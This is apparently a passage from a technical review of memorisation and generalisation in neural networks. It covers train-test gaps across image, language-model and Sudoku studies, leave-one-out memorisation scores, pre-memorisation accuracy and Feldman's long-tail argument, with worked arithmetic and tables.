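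van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, measured memorisation one example at a time. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that learn how probable different images are and can generate new ones, on handwritten digits. Their version of the leave-one-out memorisation score is the log probability of an image when it is in the training set minus its log probability when it is not. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken too long, so they left out a tenth of the images at a time and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

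At the higher of two learning rates (a setting for how far the weights move at each step), a gap between training and test loss eventually opened, but the most memorised images already had high scores before it did. At the lower rate no gap appeared, yet the highest score was still about 80. The image with that score had a log probability of about −178 when it was left out of training, which made it an extreme outlier, and about −97 when it was included, roughly the average for images of the same digit. This difference is spread over 784 pixels, so it amounts to an increase in probability of only about 11% per pixel. Still, it shows that a model can depend heavily on particular training examples while its average loss on training and test data is nearly equal.

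*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) provides weaker evidence for this purpose. Tirumala and colleagues trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which perplexity on unseen text rose. Larger models generally memorised a larger share of their training data before that point. But the researchers counted a token as memorised whenever the model's most probable guess was correct, which, as they acknowledge, is also a measure of training accuracy. A model can often guess the end of a common phrase without having stored the passage. Random strings attached to training examples avoid this ambiguity, because a model can predict them reliably only by storing them. The gap may also have been widening before test perplexity rose, since training perplexity can fall faster than test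 perplexity.

On reasoning tasks, a model's accuracy can hold steady while it gets worse at predicting the reference solutions. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 75.6% after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10, but perplexity on the reference solutions was 4.5 times higher after 10 epochs than after 3. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. They think the model had come to rely on rigid, memorised ways of writing a solution and gave low probability to other valid ones.

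When they fine-tuned the model to write programs, test perplexity similarly rose from 1.82 to 4.08 between epochs 2 and 10, while accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.6%. Their third example, a set of difficult science questions, is less convincing. Perplexity rose ninefold from epoch 2 while accuracy stayed around 25%, which is what guessing would score on that benchmark in its usual four-option format.

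High perplexity on one reference solution does not prove memorisation, because the model may assign a higher probability to another valid solution. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested whether the later checkpoint was worse in practice. On six mathematics tests that differed more from the training data, the average score fell from 60.2% at epoch 3 to 58.1% at epoch 10. When they added a neutral opening phrase to the GSM8K prompts, the later checkpoint went from slightly better than the earlier one to 1.7 points worse. These results suggest that the extra training did real but modest harm that test accuracy on familiar problems did not reveal, though they come from one pair of checkpoints, and one of the six tests improved by 1.8 points.

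This affects which checkpoint to use. In a similar run, selecting by validation accuracy gave epoch 9, while selecting by perplexity gave epoch 2. The later checkpoint was 1.3 points more accurate on tests close to the training data but 2.7 points less accurate on the others. With a second fine-tuning method, the later checkpoint did better on the close tests and equally well on the others. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity stays within a set range.

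### Accuracy before memorisation

Checkpoints can also show whether a model could solve a training problem before it had memorised the solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) measured this with pre-memorisation train accuracy, introduced in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* The measure applies to problems whose training examples include worked steps. A solution can usually be written out in many valid ways, so a model that reaches the right answer with different wording is probably not copying, while one that gives very high probability to the exact training solution may be.

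For each training problem, the calculation has four steps:

1. At every epoch, sample several answers and record the share that are correct.
2. At the same epoch, measure the model's perplexity on the training solution. If it is at or below a chosen threshold, count the problem as memorised. (One sentence in the paper has this inequality reversed, but the formulas have it the right way round.)
3. Take the highest accuracy from any epoch so far in which the problem was not yet memorised.
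4. If the current accuracy is lower than that, use the current accuracy instead.

The average over all training problems is the model's score. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and a model trains on two problems for three epochs:

| | Epoch 1: accuracy, perplexity | Epoch 2: accuracy, perplexity | Epoch 3: accuracy, perplexity | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30%, 1.9 | 70%, 1.5 | 100%, 1.1 | 70% |
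| Problem B | 0%, 2.4 | 10%, 1.6 | 100%, 1.1 | 10% |

Ordinary training accuracy is 100% at the end of training, but pre-memorisation accuracy is 40%. The model had mostly learned to solve problem A before it memorised the solution to that problem, but it could hardly solve problem B before it memorised that solution too.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of maths problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of training data. Training accuracy did not reliably predict test accuracy, since several runs with nearly perfect training accuracy had very different test accuracies. Pre-memorisation accuracy was close to test accuracy across runs and checkpoints. Its R², the share of the variation in test accuracy it explained, was 0.94 and 0.97 on GSM8K and 0.95 and 0.88 on MATH. In one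 of these four settings, they also compared it with three earlier methods of predicting the train-test gap. The correlation with the actual gap was 0.98 for their measure and −0.72, 0.59 and −0.04 for the others.

Unlike the gap, pre-memorisation accuracy also provides information about individual problems. When Kang and colleagues added a short phrase such as "We know that" to the start of a solution, accuracy fell sharply on training problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy but stayed mostly stable on those with high pre-memorisation accuracy.

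The measure matches test accuracy closely partly because it was tuned to. Kang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each combination of model and task and chose one that made the two accuracies agree. Choosing a threshold this way requires some trustworthy test results, so the measure cannot fully replace a test set that may be contaminated. But tuning alone would not explain why a single threshold worked for all the learning rates, training lengths and data sizes within each combination.

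This method is also hard to apply to the networks that started this discussion. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a network that works out the grid gives the same answer as one that has stored it. Without written steps to compare, we can't tell whether low perplexity on the correct grid comes from reasoning or recall. Mazes with several shortest paths provide slightly more evidence, because always returning the stored path would be a sign of recall.

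## How large train-test gaps usually are

Published train-test gaps range from a few percentage points to more than 95. Most of the variation comes from the amount of data and the training method, so a gap of 20 points can be ordinary in one field and a bad sign in another.

### Where the figures come from

The largest gaps come from networks trained on random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly labelled the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. These labels have no relation to the images, so a network can get them right only by memorising them, and its test accuracy can be no better than guessing. Several standard networks still got 99–100% of the training labels right, with the same settings as for the true labels and only a small factor more training time. A network that does well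 on new images may therefore also be able to memorise its whole training set.

*Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformer, Convolutional, and Hybrid Architectures* (2025) offers useful but narrow evidence on a more recent image model, the vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. It compared a vision transformer with an older network, VGG16, at classifying people's mental health from images made from recordings of their movements. Data were limited, so both models' train-test gaps are probably larger than those of classifiers trained on large photograph collections.

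Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once. The training program computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, so the logged training loss comes from text the model has not yet trained on. That loss should match the loss on held-out text of the same kind, even if the model memorizes much of the training text afterwards. To find out whether the model does better on text it has trained on, an evaluator must score the early batches again with the final weights.

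Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics repeats a smaller data set several times. The model that Ruan and colleagues trained for 10 epochs scored 76.4% on GSM8K, so its train-test gap could be at most 23.6 points. The actual gap depends on the training settings. At a very low learning rate, their model still scored below 70% on its training problems after 10 epochs.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when a checker accepts them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of such models on new problems in mathematics and three other domains. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantee covers only models whose weight changes compress to very few bits. These models kept 84–97% of the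 performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

Two studies of reinforcement learning on programs that a proof checker can verify had different results. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training reward and the share of held-out problems solved moved together throughout. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), training ran for about 13 epochs. The held-out reward was lower than the training reward on average, and the two diverged late in training. Rewards can include partial credit, so neither result measures the gap in accuracy.

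### Gaps in accuracy

The rows marked "history" are from 2016. Where only a test accuracy is available, the table gives the largest gap it allows.

| Training regime | Data set, year | Metric | Training | Test | Gap (points, rounded) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, random labels (history) | CIFAR-10, 2016 | Correct class | 100% | 9.8% | 90 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Image classifier, random labels (history) | ImageNet, 2016 | Correct class | 95.2% | 0.1% | 95 | Zhang and colleagues |
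| Image classifier, true labels (history) | CIFAR-10, 2016 | Correct class | 100% | 89.1% | 11 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Image classifier, true labels (history) | ImageNet, 2016 | Correct class | 92.2% | 77.8% | 14 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Movement images, 2025 | Correct class | above 95% | 70–78% | 17–30 | *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformer, Convolutional, and Hybrid Architectures* |
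| Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics | GSM8K, 2025 | Correct final answer | at most 100% | 76.4% | at most 24 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, compressed weight changes | Mathematics and three other domains, 2026 | Task accuracy | – | – | guarantee within 6–11% of measured accuracy | Zhu and colleagues |
| Universal transformer, 1,000 puzzles | Sudoku-Extreme, 2026 | Exact match | 100% | 8.1% | 92 | *Universal Transformers Need Memory* |
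| Same, with stronger weight decay and a penalty on computation | Sudoku-Extreme, 2026 | Exact match | 99.6% | 6.0% | 94 | *Universal Transformers Need Memory* |
| Recursive network, 1,000 puzzles | Sudoku-Extreme, 2026 | Exact match | 95.6% | 91.2% | 4 | Glass and colleagues |

The networks in the last three rows all trained on 1,000 Sudokus and their altered copies. A universal transformer also reuses its weights, because it applies one transformer layer repeatedly, but the gap between its training and test accuracy was almost as large as for the networks trained on random labels.

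Glass and colleagues found similar failures when they trained other published designs on the same data. Two of these designs, the spherical fixed-point reasoner and the recursive stem model, fitted the training puzzles almost perfectly but finished with test accuracies of only 14.7% and 19.3%.

### Gaps in loss

A gap in loss has no fixed scale, so it needs a separate table.

| Training regime | Data set, year | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
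|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining, one pass | Any text without repeats | Same as test loss on average | Same as training loss on average | about 0, because of how programs log it |
| Transformer in the no-three-in-line study | Point configurations, 2025 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0 |
| Vision transformer | Movement images, 2025 | near 0 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.7–1.5 |
| VGG16 | Movement images, 2025 | near 0 | above 2.0 | above 2 |

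VGG16 shows why accuracy and loss gaps need separate treatment. Its accuracy on held-out images settled at 75–78% while its loss on them kept rising. If the loss is the usual negative log probability of the correct class, and nearly all of it comes from the quarter of images the network got wrong, each of those images would contribute about 8. That corresponds to a probability of only 0.03% for the correct class, which would mean the network had become very confident in its mistakes.

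### Sudoku-Extreme scores and the missing training accuracies

Test accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55% to about 98% between 2025 and September 2026, but the scores come from very different amounts of data.

| Network | Year | Test accuracy | Distinct training puzzles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2025 | 55.0% | 1,000 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM | 2025 | 87.4% | 1,000 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
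| Recursive network trained with four parallel working states | January 2026 | 96.9% | 1,000 | *Speed is Confidence* |
| Recursive network with 13.6 million weights | September 2026 | 98.4% | about 3.8 million | Shakhvalieva and colleagues |

The third score, from *Speed is Confidence* (2026), is an average over several runs on a random sample of 38,400 test puzzles. The last is from *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), by Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues. They trained on the full training split without altered copies, so their score is not comparable with the others. Their comparison lists HRM at 50.0% and TRM at 87.4%. They say both were retrained on matched data, but the TRM figure is identical to the one published for training on 1,000 puzzles. In *Resample the Answer*, a TRM retrained on 1,000 puzzles reached 86.5%, so the published score is roughly reproducible.

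The result tables for these four scores give only test accuracy. Because training accuracy can't exceed 100%, the gap is at most 45 points for HRM, 12.6 for TRM and 1.6 for the September 2026 network. Among recent results on 1,000 puzzles, Glass and colleagues report both training and test accuracy, which is more informative than a higher test score alone.

### What sets the size

Each extra pass over the training data gives a network another chance to memorize the same problems. In the 40,000-epoch Sudoku run, the train-test gap grew from about 2 percentage points to 44.5.

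**Distinct examples relative to capacity.** The universal transformer trained on 1,000 puzzles solved 8.1% of unseen ones. The same design trained on 3.83 million solved about 57%, so its gap was at most 43 points. The two designs that scored so poorly in Glass and colleagues' experiments have much higher published scores with more data. The spherical fixed-point reasoner scored 96.6% after training on 5,000 distinct puzzles, and the recursive stem model scored 97.5% after training on 3.8 million, though it also used extra computation at test time.

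Capacity has the opposite effect when data are scarce. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM from two layers to four and reduced the number of repetitions to keep the computation similar, test accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. But capacity alone does not determine the gap. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any answers to n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. That comes to 102,352 weights for their version of CIFAR-10, and their networks had over a million. The same network had a gap of 14 points when trained on true labels and 90 points when trained on random ones.

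The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues turns the balance between data and capacity into a formula. With a chosen probability of 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is lower than measured training accuracy by no more than:

(1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the compressed size, in bits, of the change to the model. With 10,000 problems, very many answers to each and δ = 5%, the limit on the gap is 6.4 points if the change compresses to 100 bits and 18.8 points if it compresses to 1,000. For 5 million weights stored at 16 bits each and 1,000 problems, the limit is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A large network trained on few problems may still have a small gap, but this formula gives no reason to expect one.

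**Regularisation and augmentation.** Regularisation is any measure that discourages overfitting, such as dropout or weight decay. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues measured these gaps with the true labels:

| Measures used | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.2% | 77.8% | 14.3 |
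| Augmentation only | 92.3% | 73.0% | 19.4 |
| Weight decay only | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 |
| None | 99.5% | 59.8% | 39.7 |

A network's design can have a similar effect. In the network that Glass and colleagues prefer, different parts of the working state change at different speeds. When they made every part change at the same speed, training accuracy barely changed, at 96.1%, but test accuracy fell to 81.9%, which more than tripled the gap.

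Augmentation helps only if the answers to the altered problems follow the same rules as those in the test set. TRM's original code rotated or reflected each maze together with its stored shortest path. When a maze had several shortest paths, the transformed path was often not the one that the test set's tie-breaking rule would select. Glass and colleagues report that TRM scored 84.6% without augmentation and 11.7% with these inconsistent answers. When they recomputed the paths with the original tie-breaking rule, TRM reached 94.5% at its best checkpoint.

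**Label noise.** If 10% of the answers in both sets are wrong at random, a network that has learned only the rule scores 90% on each, with no gap. One that has also memorised the wrong training answers scores 100% on the training set and 90% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 and found that training accuracy stayed perfect while test accuracy fell steadily towards the 10% expected from guessing.

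Task difficulty limits the train-test gap when test accuracy is near 100% or training accuracy is near 0%. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of an 800-million-weight language model on 1,000 Sudokus each, with a different number of blank cells for each copy. It used a generous measure that counted a test puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The copy trained on puzzles with one blank solved 99.6% of its test puzzles, so its gap could be at most 0.4 points. The figure was 71.9% with 16 blanks and 16.4% with 32. On ordinary Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, which have about 56 blanks, the model solved none of 256, so its gap would equal its training accuracy.

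### A smaller gap does not mean a better model

Choosing the network with the smaller gap can mean choosing the one with lower test accuracy. A network that always guesses has almost no gap, and the same pattern can occur between good networks. Glass and colleagues trained a version of their network whose slowest parts changed even more slowly. It scored 93.6% on training puzzles and 90.0% on test puzzles. Its gap of 3.6 points was smaller than the preferred network's 4.4, but its test accuracy was 1.2 points lower. This was a single run with a different weight decay, and the difference in test accuracy may be due to chance.

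Diffusion models provide stronger evidence, though for loss and not accuracy. These networks learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared how well they restored noisy training images and noisy held-out images, using a relative gap:

relative gap = (held-out error − training error) / training error

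The relative gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller data sets. It was also larger in better-performing models and greatest at intermediate noise levels. With enough training, the held-out error also began to rise, so some of the largest gaps came from overfitted models.

Part of the growth could come from dividing the gap by a smaller training error. If the error falls from 1.00 to 0.50 on training images and from 1.05 to 0.55 on held-out images, the relative gap doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the absolute gap stays at 0.05.

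Kaiser and Kollmann also offer a mechanism, which they worked out for alternating training and held-out points on a circle. A perfect denoiser for a finite training set pulls each slightly noisy point towards nearby training points and never towards the held-out points between them. This denoiser has a large gap and can generate only copies of training points. Adding error to it weakens the pull, which shrinks the gap and lets the model generate new points. A small gap can therefore indicate that a model does its training task less precisely.

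### A matched control

"Typical for deep learning" is too loose to serve as a standard. Networks trained on the same 1,000 Sudokus have gaps of anywhere from 4 to 94 points, and a gap of 11 points would be ordinary for an image classifier from 2016 but impossible for a Sudoku network that scores 98%. A better comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. The most useful version for questions about memorisation follows Zhang and colleagues and trains the same network on the same inputs with shuffled answers:

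1. Reassign the training answers at random among the training problems, once, and keep that assignment throughout training. Shuffling keeps each answer as common as it was before.
2. If the training program alters problems to make more of them, apply each alteration to the problem and its new answer together.
3. Train with the same number of steps, the same regularisation and the same recursion settings as in the original run.
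4. Measure training accuracy at the same checkpoints.

Identical regularisation matters because regularisation can determine whether a network fits random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their networks, AlexNet, could fit them on CIFAR-10 without weight decay but not with it. On ImageNet, a larger network still fitted 91.2% of random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

If the control reaches 95% on shuffled answers, the network can memorize that many answers within the training time. Its accuracy on the real training problems could then come partly from memorization, regardless of the size of the train-test gap. If the control stays near 0%, memorization of whole answers is a less likely explanation for high training accuracy on the real problems, though the network could still have memorized a few. For Sudoku, the control is also harder than the real task, because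 a shuffled solution usually contradicts the digits already in the grid. The true solution agrees with those digits, so it may be easier to memorize.

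## What a small gap proves about memorisation, in arithmetic

A small gap proves that, on average, a network's correct answers to its training problems do not depend on having trained on those particular problems. This follows from the definition of the leave-one-out memorisation score, and the same definition shows how much memorisation a small gap can miss.

### The leave-one-out score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score for a single training problem. Train a network many times on all n problems and many times on the other n − 1, then compare how often it answers the remaining problem correctly:

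score of problem i = P(correct on i after training on all n) − P(correct on i after training without i)

A score of 1 means that the network always gets the problem right if it was trained on it and never does if it wasn't. A score of 0 means that training on the problem makes no difference. Negative scores are possible, but Feldman expects them to be rare. He suggests treating an answer as memorised if its score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

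Here is an invented training set of five problems:

| Problem | Accuracy after training on it | Accuracy after training without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| C | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |
| D | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| E | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Average | 98% | 78% | 0.20 |

Only the answer to D counts as memorised. The average score, 0.20, equals the 20-point difference between the two average accuracies.

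### Why the average score equals the gap

The table already contains most of the proof. The full argument has four steps:

1. The average of the scores is the average of the first accuracy minus the average of the second.
2. The first average is the training accuracy of a network trained on all n problems.
3. The second average comes from networks that each face one problem they did not train on. If all n problems are independent random draws from the same source, that problem is a fresh test problem for the network. Averaged over possible training sets, the result is therefore the test accuracy of a network trained on n − 1 problems.
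4. So, in expectation:

average score = training accuracy with n problems − test accuracy with n − 1 problems

(The lemma in Feldman's paper has the two error terms in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign. The order above follows the definition.) Feldman says that losing one training problem changes test accuracy by less than 1/n in practice, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 problems. With so small an effect, the right-hand side is the train-test gap.

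A small gap on a fresh random test set therefore limits the average amount of this kind of memorisation. If no score is negative, the share of problems with a score of at least s is also at most the gap divided by s. Glass and colleagues' preferred Sudoku network has a 4.4-point gap, so at most 8.8% of its training puzzles, or 88 out of 1,000, could have a score of 0.5 or more. A puzzle and all its altered copies must count as one problem here, because leaving out one copy would keep the others in training.

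At the other extreme, the image classifiers that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 had a gap of 90 points, so their average score was about 0.9. The score fell short of 1 because a guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.

The equation holds on average over training sets and training runs, so a single network's gap can differ by chance from the value the equation gives. Whatever the gap, test accuracy estimates how often the network will be right on further problems from the same source, provided nobody used the test set to choose the network. This is true of any method, including one that only looks up stored answers.

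Step 3 fails if the test problems come from a different source. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones, but left the test answers correct. Without regularisation, training and test accuracy both came close to 100%, so the gap was near zero even though the network had memorised wrong answers to about a third of its training problems. A network trained without one of those problems would probably give the correct sum instead of the random answer. The problem's score would therefore be close to 1, and the average over all problems about 0.35. A test set with the same share of random answers would have shown a gap of about 35 points.

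With enough weight decay, the networks memorised none of the random answers. Training accuracy then settled near 65% while test accuracy was 100%, a gap of −35 points.

### Averages hide individual problems

A 1-point gap over 10,000 training problems means that the scores add up to about 100. Every problem might have a score of 0.01, or 100 problems might have a score of 1 and the other 9,900 a score of 0. If some scores were negative, more than 100 problems could have a score of 1.

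Those 100 problems could be the ones that matter most to a claim about rule learning. Suppose the hardest 1% of puzzles in both sets require trial and error, and a network has no method for solving them but has memorised the answers to those in its training set. If it solves all the others, it scores 100% on training puzzles and 99% on test puzzles. The gap is only 1 point, yet the network can't solve any new puzzle that requires trial and error. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty would reveal this.

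Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found isolated cases of memorisation even on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that networks classify with about 99% accuracy. They found 35 pairs of training and test images in which the training image had an estimated memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

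### Shared content scores zero

Suppose every problem occurs twice in a training set and a network has stored all the answers. Removing one copy of a problem leaves the other, so the network still gets it right. Every problem's memorisation score is therefore zero, even though the network has memorised all the answers.

A model that only memorises can still show a small gap if the test problems also appear in the training set. Suppose each problem in a large pool occurs twice, and a random 90% of the pool is used for training and the rest for testing. A table of stored answers, with no ability to compute new ones, scores 100% on the training problems and about 90% on the test problems, because about 90% of the test problems have their other copy in the training set. With more copies of each problem, the gap almost disappears.

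A network can recall solutions in this way even if no two problems are identical. Each of the 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids is the solution to many puzzles, so leaving one puzzle out of training rarely removes its solution. The network can still recall that solution, and the puzzle's score stays near zero.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues observed this effect in real text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million news articles, and scored each article by how much better models predicted it when it was in their training data. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). A notice about share options, written from a template many other articles used, scored 0.04, while an unusual report in capital letters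 scored 0.65.

This suited their purpose, which was to find rare information that a model could have taken only from one document, and to ignore common phrases and public knowledge. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a network recalls common solutions.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the leave-one-out score measures generalisation, not memorisation. In their view, leaving out an example amounts to making a test set of one, and two similar examples that a network has memorised can both get low scores. They propose measuring memorisation by giving each training image a random label as well as its true class, and training an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The extra layer does not affect the rest of the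 training. Since the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.08 across images. Both can be right, because they measure different things. A network's features can identify every image while the network classifies most images by patterns that many share. A small gap therefore provides little information about how much image-specific detail a network retains.

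Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, draw a related distinction between memorising labels and memorising data. Data memorisation is keeping information about the training examples themselves, including details irrelevant to the task. The leave-one-out score measures only label memorisation, so a model with a small gap could still have stored an irrelevant string attached to a training problem.

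### High test accuracy leaves little room for a gap

A network with 98% test accuracy has a gap of at most 2 points, however much it has memorised. To see how the gap depends on the number of stored answers, suppose a network has stored a fraction m of its training answers and its general method solves any problem with probability g, whether or not the answer is stored.

- On a stored training problem, the network is always right.
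- On any other training problem, it is right with probability g.
- Training accuracy is therefore m + (1 − m)g.
- Test accuracy is g.

Subtracting gives:

gap = m + (1 − m)g − g = m(1 − g)

The table gives the gap in percentage points for several combinations:

| Share of answers stored (m) | g = 50% | g = 90% | g = 98% | g = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
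| 100% | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

A network that has stored every training answer, with a general method that is 98% accurate, has the same 2-point gap as one that has stored a fifth of the answers, with a method that is 90% accurate. This is consistent with the leave-one-out score, because a stored answer scores zero if the general method would also have produced it.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of m. Glass and colleagues' preferred network had a 4.4-point gap and failed 8.8% of test puzzles, so m = 4.4/8.8 = 0.5. You would expect the same gap from a network that had stored half of its training answers.

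That estimate assumes that the network is equally likely to store an answer whether or not its general method gets it right. If the network had stored only answers that its method got wrong, 44 stored answers out of 1,000 would explain the gap. If it had also stored answers that its method got right, it could have stored as many as 956, one for every training puzzle it solved. Measuring the two accuracies more precisely would not narrow this range much.

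The low end of the range may be more realistic, because training changes the weights most where the network's answers are wrong. But we can't tell from the gap alone where in the range a network lies.

Experiments on modular addition confirm that one network can contain both stored answers and a general method. Doshi and colleagues ranked the neurons (the network's internal units) by how regularly their weights repeated, since the known solution to this task uses periodic weights. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, accuracy on the training examples with random answers fell while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

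In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 80%, memorised answers badly corrupted the networks' output. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect, which shows that the networks had learned the rule and the memorised answers were masking it. A network may therefore have learned the rule despite a large gap, and a small gap still doesn't prove that it has memorised nothing. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, which suggests that many neurons contributed to both the rule and the memorised answers.

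### How weak the evidence is

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a network that has learned the rule has a 95% chance of showing a small gap, and a network relying on solution recall has an 80% chance, because most test problems share their solutions with training problems. These figures are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should, after seeing a small gap, give rule learning a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

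A test that models relying on recall usually fail is much more informative. If a model that has learned the rule passes with probability 0.95 and a model relying on recall passes with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a pass raises the probability that the model has learned the rule from 50% to 95%.

How much a small gap proves therefore depends on the alternative. The next table adds a third explanation, that the network has only memorised single examples, and starts with equal probabilities:

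| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a small gap | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | 33.3% | 0.95 | 54.0% |
| Recall of shared solutions | 33.3% | 0.80 | 45.5% |
| Example memorisation only | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.6% |

The small gap nearly rules out pure memorisation of examples, but it does little to distinguish between the other two explanations. A shortcut that works on both the training and test problems would be about as hard to rule out as recall.

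Testing more checkpoints does not help much. If shared solutions keep the gap small at one checkpoint, they will probably do so at the others too, so the combined ratio stays close to 1.19.

The 0.80 is the most debatable figure, though it is reasonable for a task with few distinct solutions and a random split. If hardly any test problems shared a solution or template with the training set, recall would usually produce a large gap, so a small gap would be much stronger evidence against recall.

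### Why memorising can improve test accuracy

Feldman argues that on many kinds of data the most accurate learner has to memorise, whereas the usual argument from a small gap also treats memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman starts from the observation that real data sets have a long tail, meaning that many rare types of case together make up a substantial share of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, each seen from different angles and in different surroundings.

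In a training set of n examples, some types of example will occur exactly once. If a learner can't work out the label for such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising the label. A type with a frequency of about 1/n is likely to turn up again in new data, where the memorised label will be useful, but a much rarer type probably won't. The learner can't tell from one example how common the type is, so it has to memorise all such labels to avoid missing the useful ones.

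Feldman turns this into a lower bound on a learner's error on new data:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong in training)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it occurred exactly once in the training set. If α is the unknown frequency of a type, then:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, and the third is a third as frequent. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their type, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that does not memorise these one-off examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on a task with ten equally common classes, where the lowest possible error is about 15%.

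Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on photographs. About 32% of the training images in ImageNet had an estimated memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. So the memorised images were slightly more useful than average.

A more selective test on CIFAR-100 gave a clearer result. Feldman and Zhang removed only the memorised images that strongly affected a particular test image, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images that the removed ones had affected. Part of the benefit of memorising these images is an artefact of the data, because the strongest effects almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, one in the training set and one in the test set. But more than 80% of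 the effects were weaker, and most of those involved images that were merely similar.

Preventing memorisation has mixed effects, as Feldman's theory would predict. Becker and colleagues penalised a network whenever an extra output layer could predict random labels. On the full ImageNet training set, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, and on smaller portions of ImageNet it did not help. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. This supports Feldman's theory only indirectly, because Becker and colleagues measure memorisation differently.

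A training method can also keep the gap small but lower accuracy. Differential privacy strictly limits how much any single example can change a model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a model that classified photographs of house numbers with 82.7% accuracy when trained with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. Some of that loss may occur because the noise such methods add to training also interferes with learning common patterns.

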